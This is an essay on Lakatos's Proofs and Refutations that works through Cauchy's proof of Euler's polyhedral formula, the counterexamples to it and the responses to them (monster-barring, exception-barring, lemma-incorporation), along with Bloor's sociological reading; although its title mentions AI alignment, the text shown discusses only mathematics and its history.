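# Lakatos on how counterexamples change definitions, in mathematics and in AI alignment

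## Lakatos's question and Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science who did most of his philosophical work in Britain. His main work on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, follows a single theorem about polyhedra (solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids) from the 1750s to the end of the nineteenth century. In that time mathematicians proved the theorem several times, found solids for which it fails, and argued about whether those solids were polyhedra at all. Lakatos asked what a mathematician ought to do when someone finds such a counterexample. The mathematician can give up the theorem, change the meaning of "polyhedron", or go back to the proof and look for the step that went wrong. Lakatos thought that this choice largely decides whether anybody learns anything from the counterexample. His answer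 amounts to a theory of where mathematical definitions come from.

### How the text came about

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos grew up in Debrecen as Imre Lipsitz, lost his mother and grandmother at Auschwitz, and became a committed communist. In 1947 he took a doctorate with a thesis on concept formation in the natural sciences, while working at the Ministry of Education, where he vetted university teachers for political reliability. The regime he had helped set up arrested him in 1950 and held him until 1953, mostly in the prison camp at Recsk. He then found work at the Mathematics Institute of the Hungarian Academy of Science, where he translated *How to Solve It*, by the mathematician George Pólya, and first got hold of the philosopher Karl Popper's works. He left Hungary in November 1956, after Soviet tanks put down the uprising,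 and within two months he was at King's College, Cambridge, with a fellowship to do a second doctorate.

He wrote the first version of *Proofs and Refutations* there in 1958–59, read it to Popper's seminar in London in March 1959, and put an improved version into his 1961 thesis. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* printed it in four parts in 1963 and 1964. Lakatos was still working on a book version when he died suddenly in 1974. John Worrall and Elie Zahar edited the book, which came out in 1976. It adds a second chapter on the same theorem and two appendices, one of which is another case study, from analysis.

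Lakatos dedicated *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) to Pólya and Popper, and his thesis also credits the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel as a source. Pólya had studied heuristic, the guessing and testing that precede a proof, and he suggested the polyhedron theorem as a case study when he met Lakatos in 1958. Popper held that scientists advance by proposing bold conjectures and trying to refute them. Lakatos extended this view to mathematics, which Popper had left out, but disagreed with him about what a refutation does. Popper thought it eliminates the conjecture, whereas in Lakatos's history something close to the refuted claim often survives in improved form. Lakatos took from Hegel the idea that concepts themselves change in the course of an argument, so that by the end of a dispute people may no longer mean by their words what they meant at the start.

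The combination was less new than it looked. Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg, in *Kneebone and Lakatos*, point to two forgotten papers of 1955 and 1957 by the British logician Geoffrey Kneebone, who contrasted deductive reasoning, which works with fixed concepts, with dialectical reasoning, which always develops them. Lakatos owned copies of both papers and wrote notes in the margins ("excellent" beside one sentence, "not true" beside another), but he never cited Kneebone in print. Nobody knows when he made the notes, and the earliest surviving letter between the two men dates from June 1962, after Lakatos's thesis, so Tanswell and colleagues leave open whether Kneebone influenced him. For them, the larger difference is that Kneebone described a dialectical philosophy of mathematics, while Lakatos worked through an actual case.

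### The view Lakatos attacked

Lakatos argued against what he called formalism, the view that mathematics is nothing more than its formal systems, which consist of axioms, rules for deriving one string of symbols from another, and the resulting theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used the label broadly enough to cover the rival programmes of logicism and intuitionism too, because all of them were attempts to give mathematics secure foundations and did little to explain how it grows.

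On the formalist view, definitions are only "abbreviatory devices", a phrase Lakatos borrows from the logician Alonzo Church. They shorten the text, and in theory one could do without them. If so, nobody can discover that a definition of "polyhedron" was a bad one; one can only choose another abbreviation. Lakatos thought the historical record was evidence against this view, because mathematicians had usually proposed and fought over definitions when a counterexample turned up, and they fought as if the outcome mattered.

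Lakatos also objected to the formalist account of discovery. He wrote that a suitably programmed machine could settle some questions inside a formal system in a finite time, such as whether a given string of formulas is a valid proof. For the other questions, he wrote, formalists could offer only luck and insight. Lakatos denied that working mathematicians face this choice between mechanical checking and blind guessing. He claimed that they criticise and repair their guesses in ways that a philosopher can describe and teach.

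A formalist could reply that how people discovered a theorem is a matter for psychology and has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. This seems a fair answer to Lakatos's account of discovery, but a weaker one to his point about definitions. A formal proof starts from definitions that somebody has already chosen, and its validity cannot show whether they chose well.

Lakatos wrote the work as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, where a Teacher offers a proof and advanced pupils named after Greek letters criticize it. Each pupil represents an attitude that real mathematicians took, and some speak in those mathematicians' own words. Sigma's first speech, for example, comes from Euler. In it he admits that he has no strict proof but thinks so many successful cases leave no doubt. The footnotes give the real history. Lakatos called the dialogue "rationally reconstructed" history,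 meaning that the pupils make the moves in an order that makes sense, while the real mathematicians often made them decades apart or missed them. Critics have asked whether this is history at all, and Lakatos did not help his case by joking in another footnote that actual history is often a caricature of its rational reconstruction. The sensible approach is to take the argument from the dialogue and the evidence from the footnotes.

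### Euler's formula

The theorem concerns three numbers: V, the number of a polyhedron's vertices or corners, E, the number of its edges, and F, the number of its faces. Euler's formula is the claim that

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base, has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 faces, and 4 − 6 + 4 = 2.

The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler came to the formula while trying to classify solids. Polygons can be classified by their number of sides, but the number of faces is not enough to classify solids. A pyramid on a square base and a prism on a triangular base both have 5 faces, but the pyramid has 5 vertices and 8 edges and the prism has 6 vertices and 9 edges. (The formula holds for both.) To compare such solids, Euler needed to count edges, and he had to introduce a word for them, *acies*, because the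 older word for a side was for flat figures.

The case of René Descartes shows how much depended on that step. He nearly reached the formula more than a century earlier. In a manuscript of about 1639, which survives through Leibniz's copy, Descartes stated that the number of plane angles on a solid (the corners of all its faces, counted face by face) equals 2F + 2V − 4, and that there are twice as many plane angles as edges. Together these statements give 2E = 2F + 2V − 4, which is Euler's formula after dividing by two, but Descartes never combined them. Lakatos thinks he saw no reason to, because he still thought of solids in terms of faces and angles. Malkevitch (2004), in *Euler's Polyhedral Formula*, agrees that Descartes did not take the step, but is more inclined to attribute this to the ordinary hazards of exploration.

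Euler announced his result in a letter to Christian Goldbach in 1750 and in the same year wrote *Elements of the doctrine of solids*, which appeared in 1758. It gives the formula as S + H = A + 2, where S, H and A are the numbers of solid angles, faces and edges. Stemkoski recounts in *Investigating Euler's Polyhedral Formula Using Original Sources* that Euler admitted at once that he had no firm proof and worked through eight classes of examples instead.

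In 1751 Euler tried to prove the formula by slicing off one vertex at a time, together with the pyramid beneath it, until only a tetrahedron remained, and checking that no slice alters V − E + F. Cutting one corner off a cube, through the three neighbouring corners, leaves a solid with 7 vertices, 12 edges and 7 faces, so the sum is still 2. The method can fail at a vertex where four or more edges meet. The cut then needs more than one plane, there are several ways to make it, and a bad choice can leave two solids that touch only along an edge, for which the sum is no longer 2. *The Flaw in Euler's Proof of His Polyhedral Formula* (Francese and Richeson, 2007) is about this error. Malkevitch calls the argument incorrect but adds that later results make Euler's technique usable. He credits the first sound proof to Adrien-Marie Legendre, who relied on measurement rather than counting.

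### Cauchy's proof on a cube

The proof that the Teacher presents goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, in 1811. It has three steps.

We can imagine the cube as hollow and made of thin rubber. We cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but no vertex or edge disappears, and only F has changed, from 6 to 5. So the formula holds for the cube exactly if V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. The network looks like a small square inside a large one, with a line from each inner corner to the nearest outer corner. We label the outer corners A, B, C, D in order, and the inner corners a, b, c, d, with a nearest to A and so on.

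Next, we draw a diagonal across every face that is not yet a triangle. The cube has five such faces left, and we can use the diagonals Ab, Bc, Cd, Da and ac. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so E and F both go up by one and the sum stays the same.

The last step removes the ten triangles one at a time. Triangle ABb has the edge AB on the outer rim. Removing it takes away that edge and one face, but its corners stay because other triangles still use them, so the sum does not change. The same is true of BCc, CDd and DAa. This leaves the inner square with a triangle on each side. Removing one of these, Aab, takes away the vertex A, two edges and one face, and the sum is again unchanged, since −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. Removing the other three in the same way leaves the two triangles that make up the inner square. Removing one of those also takes away a vertex, two edges and a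 face, and leaves a single triangle.

| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face cut out, the rest flattened | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Five diagonals added | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Four rim triangles removed | 8 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Four teeth removed | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| One of the last two triangles removed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For a triangle, the sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The sum never changed after the first cut, so it must have been 1 for the flat network and 2 for the cube. Counting is quicker for a cube, but the proof is attractive because none of its three steps appears to depend on the solid being a cube.

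Many nineteenth-century mathematicians considered Euler's formula settled. Lakatos quotes Ernest de Jonquières, who wrote in 1890 that after Cauchy's proof the formula was "absolutely indubitable" for all sorts of polyhedra.

### Proof, lemma and two kinds of counterexample

The pupils are harder to convince. Alpha asks how the Teacher knows that every polyhedron can be stretched flat once one face is removed. Beta asks whether drawing a new diagonal always makes a new face. Gamma asks whether removing a triangle always takes away either one edge or two edges and a vertex. The Teacher says he is not sure of any of this. Alpha complains that they had one conjecture before and now have at least three.

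Lakatos uses the word "proof" for a thought-experiment that splits a conjecture into smaller claims, called lemmas, without guaranteeing that they are true. Splitting the conjecture connects a claim about solids to a different body of knowledge, here the behaviour of rubber sheets, and gives critics more claims to challenge. Most mathematicians would object to calling an argument a "proof" when it may prove nothing, and the Teacher concedes that the name is a little misleading. But historians need some word for Cauchy's argument, which had some value even though it was not a valid demonstration.

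A counterexample can refute the conjecture, a lemma used to prove it, or both. It is global if it refutes the conjecture and local if it refutes a lemma. A counterexample that is local but not global exposes a flaw in the proof without refuting the conjecture.

Gamma supplies one of these from the cube. Suppose that the first triangle to go is abc, from the middle of the network, as one might lift a piece out of a jigsaw puzzle. All three of its edges belong to neighbouring triangles too, so no edge and no vertex goes with it. The count becomes 8 − 17 + 9 = 0. Neither pattern applies, and the lemma about removing triangles is false. The formula is unharmed, since the cube still has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. (Gamma claims that only the tetrahedron escapes this objection. That is not quite right, since a square pyramid flattened with its base cut out also has every triangle on the rim.)

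The Teacher amends the lemma by adding one word, so that only *boundary* triangles, those with an edge on the rim, are removed one by one. He calls this a trifling observation, a phrase Lakatos takes from the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier, who had corrected a proof of Euler's in a similar way. Gamma answers that the new lemma is also false, and gives an order of removal that refutes it. In the labelling used above, one such order begins CDd, BCc, Cdc, Dad, acd, abc, Aab. Each of these triangles is on the boundary when it is removed, and each removal follows one of the two patterns. Three triangles are left, with 6 − 8 + 3 = 1. Two of them, ABb and Bbc, share an edge, and the third, DAa, touches them only at the corner A. Removing ABb, which is on the boundary, takes away two edges but no vertices, because the other two triangles still use A, B and b. That leaves two separate triangles,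 and 6 − 6 + 2 = 2.

The Teacher declines to defend the lemma by claiming that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal does not break up the network. He says honesty forbids disguising a change of position with the words "I meant". The new reading would not have saved the lemma anyway. With the last three triangles above, anyone who keeps the network in one piece must eventually remove a triangle attached to the rest by a single corner. This removes three edges and two vertices, which fits neither pattern.

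His next version is that the triangles *can* be numbered so that removing them in that order leaves V − E + F unchanged until the last triangle. This may well be true, but the pupil Kappa notices that the third step of the thought-experiment has gone. The original instruction was to remove triangles in any order, while the new lemma asserts that a right order exists and gives no way to find it. Kappa adds that the first lemmas looked obvious, while the patched one does not look plausible. The Teacher replies that obvious claims tend to be refuted quickly, and that a clumsy claim that has been through criticism has a better chance.

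He turned out to be right about this lemma, at least for convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. The Geometry Junkyard's *Euler's Formula, Proof 13*, from David Eppstein's collection of proofs, adds the missing condition that one must be able to travel between any two points inside the network without touching its rim. In the bad order above, removing Aab breaks this condition one move before the sum goes wrong. A theorem of Peter Mani on what geometers call shellings implies that a right order always exists, and the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Proving Euler's Polyhedral Formula by Deleting Edges* credits that theorem with making Cauchy's proof correct. *Euler Polyhedron Formula*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, remarks that Lakatos's discussion leaves one "wondering whether the theorem even holds", and gives a machine-checked proof for convex polyhedra by a different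 method.

The formula holds for convex solids, but neither Euler nor the Teacher uses the word "convex" in stating it. Alpha's next example is a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 rather than 2.

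## Keeping the theorem by redefining "polyhedron"

Alpha's hollow cube refutes both the formula and the first lemma of the proof, so it is both a global and a local counterexample. The surface will not stretch flat whichever face we cut out, because the walls of the hollow do not touch the outside of the cube. Lhuilier described the solid in 1812–13, soon after Cauchy published his proof, and the German mineralogist Johann Hessel rediscovered it in 1832. Lakatos notes that both men got the idea from mineral collections, where they had seen opaque crystals inside translucent ones. Hessel mentioned cubes of lead sulphide in crystals of calcium fluoride.

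The pupil Delta rejects the hollow cube as a counterexample because the class has already proved the theorem. He calls the cube "a monster, a pathological case" and denies that it is a polyhedron. Lakatos named this response monster-barring. It saves a conjecture by redefining its terms to exclude the counterexample, without looking at the proof. *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) traces the word "monster" back to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who used it in 1908 for functions so irregular that they seemed to serve no purpose.

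### Four counterexamples and the definitions that kept them out

So far nobody in the class has defined "polyhedron". Gamma now offers Legendre's definition from 1794, which counts any solid bounded by flat faces, including the hollow cube. Delta answers that a polyhedron is a surface made up of polygons, not a solid. By that definition the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and the formula holds for each. He adds that a pregnant woman does not refute the claim that human beings have one head. Lakatos found Delta's answer in the papers that Jonquières read to the French Academy in 1890. Jonquières required that a point be able to move continuously over the whole surface of a polyhedron, and no point can get from the outer cube to the inner one.

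Alpha then joins two tetrahedra along an edge. The pair has 6 vertices, 11 edges and 8 faces, and 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Two tetrahedra that touch only at a corner also give 3, since 7 − 12 + 8 = 3. Hessel discovered both pairs in 1832, after Lhuilier had missed them. Each pair forms one connected surface, so Jonquières's requirement does not exclude them. In 1865 August Möbius gave two conditions that exclude both pairs. Exactly two faces must meet at every edge, and it must be possible to travel from the inside of any face to the inside of any other without passing through a vertex. The first pair fails the first condition because four faces meet at the shared edge. The second pair fails the second because the only route between the tetrahedra passes through their shared corner. Lakatos complains that modern textbooks give Möbius's definition without explaining what it was for.

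Gamma's next example is the small stellated dodecahedron, a star-shaped solid that the astronomer Johannes Kepler drew in 1619 and called the urchin. Its faces are 12 pentagrams, five-pointed stars drawn with five straight strokes, and they pass through one another. If each pentagram counts as one face, with its five strokes as edges and its five tips as vertices, then vertices minus edges plus faces is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Louis Poinsot rediscovered the solid and pointed out in 1809 that Euler's formula fails for it. The urchin satisfies Möbius's conditions for a polyhedron, so Delta turns to the definition of a polygon. In a polygon, he says, exactly two edges meet at each vertex and the edges have no other points in common. The strokes of a pentagram cross, so a pentagram is not a polygon and the urchin has no proper faces. Gamma would keep only the first condition. He thinks the crossings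 are an accident of drawing on a flat board, because they vanish if we build the star from wooden rods and lift one of them slightly.

The dispute over star polygons was much older than the trouble with Euler's formula. Delta asks what the area of a pentagram could be, and Lakatos shows in a footnote that mathematicians had already answered this. A. L. F. Meister around 1770 and Möbius in 1827 worked with a wider notion of area, in which some parts of a star count more than once. Poinsot argued that the equation for the side of a regular heptagon in a given circle also yields the sides of two star-shaped heptagons, so algebra gives no basis for separating them. People therefore had reasons for and against star polygons that had nothing to do with V − E + F. Delta's definition of a polygon is monster-barring because he adopts it to save the formula. It also excludes more than he needs, since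 it rules out the great stellated dodecahedron, another solid with 12 pentagrams for faces, which satisfies the formula (20 − 30 + 12 = 2).

The last of the four is a picture frame, again from Lhuilier. Four bars with mitred corners have 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The frame is a single surface, it meets both of Möbius's conditions, and its faces are ordinary quadrilaterals. Jonquières had a definition to exclude this case too. He observed that any plane through a point in the opening cuts the frame in two separate polygons. Delta says that in a genuine polyhedron, at least one plane through any given point has a single polygon as its cross-section. Lakatos wonders whether Jonquières noticed that this test also excludes some dented solids that have no tunnel. Gamma then offers a plain cylinder, which passes every test so far but for which the sum is 1.

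### The definition that ends the argument

During this exchange, Alpha loses patience and suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. He is joking, but two mathematicians had come close to proposing this seriously. Ludwig Schläfli, who accepted star solids in general, wrote in 1852 that the urchin was not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula. Richard Baltzer suggested in 1860 that solids that violate the formula were "non-genuine" polyhedra and should have their own name.

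After that, the theorem is true by definition, so no counterexample can refute it and no proof can support it. "All polyhedra satisfy Euler's formula" now means only that whatever satisfies the formula satisfies it. To find out whether a solid is a polyhedron, we have to count its vertices, edges and faces, and by then we already know whether the formula holds. The question that made the formula interesting, which solids satisfy it and why, is still open, but under Baltzer's proposal we have to word it differently.

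The proposal also sorts solids badly. Suppose we make the picture frame by sawing a square hole through one block of wood, and count the front and back as one ring-shaped face each. The frame then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. On Baltzer's usage it is a genuine polyhedron, but it stops being one if we draw mitre lines across the corners. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) observes that the formula did turn out to pick out a class worth naming, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. This is true as long as rings do not count as faces. But it is a discovery only because we can tell whether a solid deforms into a sphere without checking the formula.

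### What Lakatos held against monster-barring

The Teacher congratulates Delta on his skill but rejects his method. He calls it "a sometimes deft but always ad hoc redefinition", which can dispose of any counterexample. Each new definition fits one awkward figure and gives no reason to expect that the next figure won't be another counterexample. Delta also never asks which step of Cauchy's argument fails for the frame or the hollow cube. He is sure that Cauchy proved the theorem, so he looks for the fault in the example, and after four definitions the class has learned nothing more about the proof.

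Alpha's angriest complaint is about honesty. Delta introduces his version of Möbius's conditions with the words "I meant", which the Teacher had refused to use in defence of his own lemma. Alpha says that the old concept seems to have as many hidden clauses as there are counterexamples, and that a wonderful guess has become dogma, and then he walks out. In *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, Downing asks why the monster-barrers did not state the precise definition at the start if they had always meant it.

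A decent answer to this charge is that people rarely spell out what nobody has yet questioned, and Lakatos lets a later pupil defend the monster-barrers on such grounds. The other two charges are harder to answer, although they apply to some of the definitions more than to others. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, even call these definitions "proof-generated", Lakatos's term for concepts shaped by the needs of a proof. That cannot be right for most of them, since Delta settles on them without consulting the proof. It is more plausible for the first definition, because when Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, he adds that one can stretch it out on a blackboard, which is the opening step of Cauchy's proof.

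A definition with a poor origin can also turn out well. Lakatos concedes that topologists are happy to treat polyhedra as surfaces, because they want to study surfaces. Delta's theorem is also better than his original one, because it no longer covers the hollow cube or the frame. Alpha himself makes this point later. The improvement is hard to see because the wording, "All polyhedra are Eulerian", hasn't changed, and Delta cannot acknowledge it without admitting that the original claim was false.

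### Giving up, listing exceptions, recounting

Gamma's first reaction to the hollow cube is the opposite of Delta's. He says that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as well as ten do, so the class should scrap both the conjecture and the proof and try something new. Lakatos calls this surrender. It is logically sound and avoids a quarrel over words, but it discards an argument that works for cubes, pyramids, prisms and many other solids without explaining why it works for them. The Teacher defends the proof by comparing it to Columbus's voyage, which was worthwhile even though he did not reach India. In this part of the dialogue Lakatos names no real mathematician who gave up on Euler's formula, which is not surprising given how many solids obey it.

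Beta takes a middle course, called exception-barring. He accepts the counterexamples as real polyhedra rather than monsters, but restricts the theorem to exclude them. He does this in two ways. At first he excludes only the exceptions he has seen, claiming that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the Teacher asks about the twin tetrahedra, Beta adds "multiple structure" to the list. Lhuilier had worked like this, and both he and Joseph Gergonne, who edited the journal that printed his paper, believed that his list of exceptions was complete. Hessel's twin tetrahedra showed twenty years later that it was not. The method does treat exceptions as worth studying for their own sake, and what Beta says about them is honest. But a list of known exceptions gives no assurance about unknown ones.

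Beta accepts this and now claims the formula only for convex polyhedra, where he expects no trouble. Legendre had made the same restriction in a note in fine print, and in the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel did something similar in analysis when he confined doubtful theorems about functions to power series. The machine-checked proof confirms that the formula holds for convex polyhedra, but Beta gives no reason for it beyond what he calls insight, and the Teacher doubts that he is as safe as he thinks. The Teacher also worries that Beta may have excluded many solids for which the formula holds, and he is right. An L-shaped block is not convex, yet it has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Cauchy's rubber-sheet argument also works on this block, so the argument does not depend on convexity.

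When asked whether the proof proves his new theorem, Beta can at first only say "Well . . .". Lakatos allows that retreating to convex solids can be a sensible start. A mathematician who then goes through the proof and notices that it never uses convexity is on the way to lemma-incorporation, the method Lakatos preferred, which makes the broken step of the proof a condition of the theorem. Others only printed the theorem and its exceptions side by side. Bérard even argued in 1818–19 for a special class of propositions that rest on true principles but still have exceptions. Another pupil, Eta, says that reading such things at school drove him to monster-barring. His reaction is understandable, since a general statement with exceptions is false, and Delta at least wanted a true theorem.

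Rho, finally, denies that there are any exceptions. Where the others see twelve pentagrams in the urchin, he sees sixty triangles. The solid looks like an ordinary dodecahedron with a five-sided pyramid on each of its 12 faces, and the pyramids have 60 triangular sides in total. The 12 tips and the 20 corners of the dodecahedron underneath make 32 vertices, and the 60 sloping edges and the dodecahedron's own 30 make 90 edges. The formula then holds, since 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. This is monster-adjustment, which still counts the example as a polyhedron but describes it differently.

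The triangular count comes from Jonquières. Ludwig Matthiessen had gone further in 1863 and claimed that every apparent exception has hidden faces and edges, and that counting them restores the formula. For instance, if a small cube sits in the middle of a larger cube's top face, the face around it is a ring, and the count is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Two extra lines across the ring split it into two faces, and the sum becomes 16 − 26 + 12 = 2. Poinsot showed in 1809 that the formula fails for the urchin, but in 1858 he declared that it holds for every polyhedron, including star polyhedra, and gave no sign that he had ever thought otherwise. Lakatos explains this by a remark at the start of the later paper, that one can reduce the whole theory of polyhedra to the case of triangular faces.

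Rho's recount is correct, and it shows that V − E + F depends on what we agree to count as a face, which the other pupils had overlooked. But he has no argument that the triangles are the true faces and the pentagrams an illusion. Alpha accepts both descriptions, and under one of them the urchin is still a counterexample. Rho prefers the other because it saves the theorem. Hessel had used the same device for a better purpose thirty years before Matthiessen, drawing extra edges on awkward solids to show how they differed from similar solids that obey the formula.

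### The order of events

In the classroom, each definition leads to a new counterexample, which leads to another definition. The dates in Lakatos's footnotes do not follow that pattern.

| Step in the dialogue | Counterexample published | Excluding definition published |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow cube | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Jonquières, 1890 |
| Twin tetrahedra | Hessel, 1832 | Möbius, 1865 |
| Urchin | Kepler, 1619; Poinsot, 1809 | An old dispute about polygons, with no single author |
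| Picture frame | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Jonquières, 1890 |

The first and last definitions in the dialogue come from the same paper, and Möbius's, which appears between them, is a quarter of a century older. Poinsot had refuted the general formula two years before Cauchy proved it. Nobody devised the picture frame to defeat Möbius's definition, and Jonquières was working with exceptions that had been known for nearly eighty years. Jonquières also did not always argue as Delta does. He barred solids with cavities and tunnels as monsters, but he adjusted the urchin and the cube with a smaller cube on top.

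Delta's strongest language comes from writing about a different subject. When he turns in disgust from "lamentable" polyhedra, he is paraphrasing an 1893 letter by Charles Hermite about functions without derivatives, and his remark about a museum of deformities adapts Poincaré on the same topic. Lakatos says so in his notes and adds, of the Poincaré passage, that the change of subject makes no difference. But it makes some difference if we want to know how geometers felt about polyhedra, since Jonquières, in the passages Lakatos quotes, is firm but hardly horrified.

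Bağçe and Başkent think the dialogue's departures from history don't matter, because Lakatos was interested in how theories change and had warned his readers that the dialogue was a reconstruction. This seems right for the argument against monster-barring, since a definition that ignores the proof teaches us nothing about the proof, whether it arrives after a minute or after eighty years. But Lakatos also claimed that informal mathematics grows by the constant criticism and improvement of guesses, and the order of events is evidence about that. The footnotes support this claim less well than the dialogue does. August Crelle "proved" the formula for all polyhedra in a textbook of 1826–27, well after Lhuilier's paper. Johann Grunert did not know of the picture frame in 1827, and Poinsot did not know of it in 1858. For much of the century, mathematicians usually had not heard of these counterexamples,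 and no pupil in the dialogue represents that ignorance.

Alpha accuses Delta of changing his position after every defeat. That accusation doesn't fit Jonquières, who was working through a list of exceptions that others had drawn up long before. But the charge that he tailored his definitions to the exceptions is, if anything, stronger, because he knew exactly which figures he needed to exclude and wrote one test for the cavity and another for the tunnel.

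### Bloor on why communities respond differently

Lakatos describes the responses well but says little about why a mathematician chooses one over another. In *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978), David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, looked for the answer in how people organise their institutions. He borrowed his theory from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who had argued that the animals forbidden in Leviticus are the ones that fit badly into its classification. The pig, for example, has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud. In her view, how strongly a society reacts to such misfits depends on its "group", the strength of the boundary between members and outsiders, and its "grid", the amount of rank and division inside.

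Bloor matched each combination with one of Lakatos's methods. A small, closed community with few internal ranks (high group, low grid) fears contamination from outside and bars monsters. A community with a strong boundary and many settled ranks (high group, high grid) is used to finding places for awkward cases, so it adjusts them or classes them as exceptions. A community with many internal divisions but little group loyalty (low group, high grid) keeps both the theorem and the counterexample without trying to reconcile them. An open, competitive community (low group, low grid) rewards people who turn an anomaly into something new, and Bloor expected such communities to use counterexamples to improve proofs, as Lakatos recommended.

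Bloor tested this by trying to explain why mathematicians began to use counterexamples in that way only in the 1840s, as Lakatos thought they had. Lakatos had said that the wrong method held them back. Bloor found this circular and turned instead to R. S. Turner's history of the Prussian universities. In the eighteenth century these were guild-like bodies that chose their own professors. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, the government took over appointments and judged candidates by their publications and their standing among specialists elsewhere. It had wanted scholars who would stand for the unity of knowledge, but by about 1840 it had a competitive profession in which anyone who hoped for a chair had to make discoveries.

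The timing fits, but the place fits less well. Philipp Seidel, the mathematician whom Lakatos credited with the new method, worked in Munich, in Bavaria, and Bloor acknowledged that Turner's evidence covers only Prussia. Bloor also raised the more general difficulty that Lakatos's pupils share one classroom yet take every position on the chart. Real people too may argue in a style that belongs to the institution they would like to have rather than the one they are in. Bloor replied that the theory concerns the public knowledge of a community and need not predict what any one member will say. This protects the theory but weakens its evidence, most of which consists of what individual mathematicians wrote. By his own account, two monster-barrers who have to put up with each other can produce a body of knowledge in the style of monster-adjustment, which makes it hard to say what would count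 as a failed prediction.

Jonquières is a problem for the individual version of the theory. In 1890 he barred some solids and adjusted others in the same pair of papers, presented to the same Academy, so his social surroundings cannot explain why he treated them differently. A simpler explanation is that some solids are easier to reinterpret than others. The urchin can easily also be seen as sixty triangles, while anyone looking at a mitred frame will probably see only sixteen flat faces around a hole.

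Bloor drew a stronger conclusion, that mathematics is whatever emerges from such negotiations "and nothing more". The frame gives him some support, since its sum is 0 or 2 depending on whether a ring may count as a face, and a community has to decide that. But once the community has decided what counts as a face, an edge and a vertex, the sum is fixed. For the mitred frame it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, whether or not the community calls the frame a polyhedron.

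## Turning a failed step of the proof into a new concept

The Teacher accepts the mitred picture frame as a polyhedron, so he has to give up the claim that all polyhedra satisfy Euler's formula, but he keeps Cauchy's proof. When he applies the proof to the frame, it fails at the first step, because the surface can't be stretched flat whichever face we remove.

We can check this with two loops. One runs round the frame along all four bars, and the other goes round a single bar, like a ring on a finger. They cross once, and we can always draw them so that they avoid the missing face. On a flat sheet, two closed loops that cross once must cross again, so this surface can't be stretched flat onto the blackboard. Alpha explains the failure by inflation instead. A rubber cube inflates into a ball, while a rubber frame inflates into a torus, the shape of an inner tube. Only the solids that become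 balls will lie flat after losing a face.

### Two conditions from two broken steps

The Teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if we can stretch its surface flat after removing a face, and he now claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. Cauchy's proof assumed that every polyhedron can be stretched flat in this way. The frame refuted that lemma, so the Teacher has made it a condition of the theorem, a method Lakatos calls lemma-incorporation.

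Delta needed four definitions to exclude the hollow cube, the twin tetrahedra, the urchin and the frame. The Teacher's single condition, that a solid be simple, excludes them all. It also excludes less than Beta's restriction to convex solids, since the L-shaped block is simple but not convex. Unlike Beta, the Teacher has to find the lemma that failed and state it exactly.

Alpha says that he understands the method and will show this by refuting its first result. His counterexample, which Lhuilier had noticed in 1812–13, is a large cube with a smaller cube set in the middle of its top face. The solid is simple, but V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 rather than 2.

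The proof goes wrong at the step where we draw diagonals. Suppose we cut out the bottom of the large cube and flatten the rest. The network has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, where the proof requires 1. One of the faces is a ring around the small cube. The first line we draw across it, from an outer corner to an inner corner, adds an edge but no face, just as one snip leaves a paper ring in one piece. The sum drops to 1. Every later diagonal splits a face, and the rest of the proof works as usual until one triangle is left, with a sum of 1. If we add back one for the drop and one for the missing bottom, we get 3, the correct count. Cauchy's procedure still works on this solid, provided we keep track of the step that went wrong.

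Ring-shaped faces are easy to overlook. Lakatos quotes Hugo Steinhaus, who wrote in 1960 that if one divides the globe into countries, V + F = E + 2 "whatever the political situation may be". Lakatos asks what Steinhaus would do about San Marino and West Berlin, which each lay wholly inside another country.

Beta wants to add the condition that all faces are triangles. This condition would exclude the ordinary cube, and it is not the lemma that failed. The proof only needs a diagonal to cut its face in two. The Teacher calls faces with this property "simply connected", and the theorem becomes: for a simple polyhedron with simply connected faces, V − E + F = 2.

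| Step of Cauchy's proof | What the step requires | Solid that breaks it | Condition in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut out a face and flatten the rest | The surface will lie flat | Picture frame | The polyhedron is simple |
| Draw diagonals | Each diagonal splits a face | Cube on a cube | The faces are simply connected |
| Remove the triangles one by one | A suitable order exists | None offered | None |

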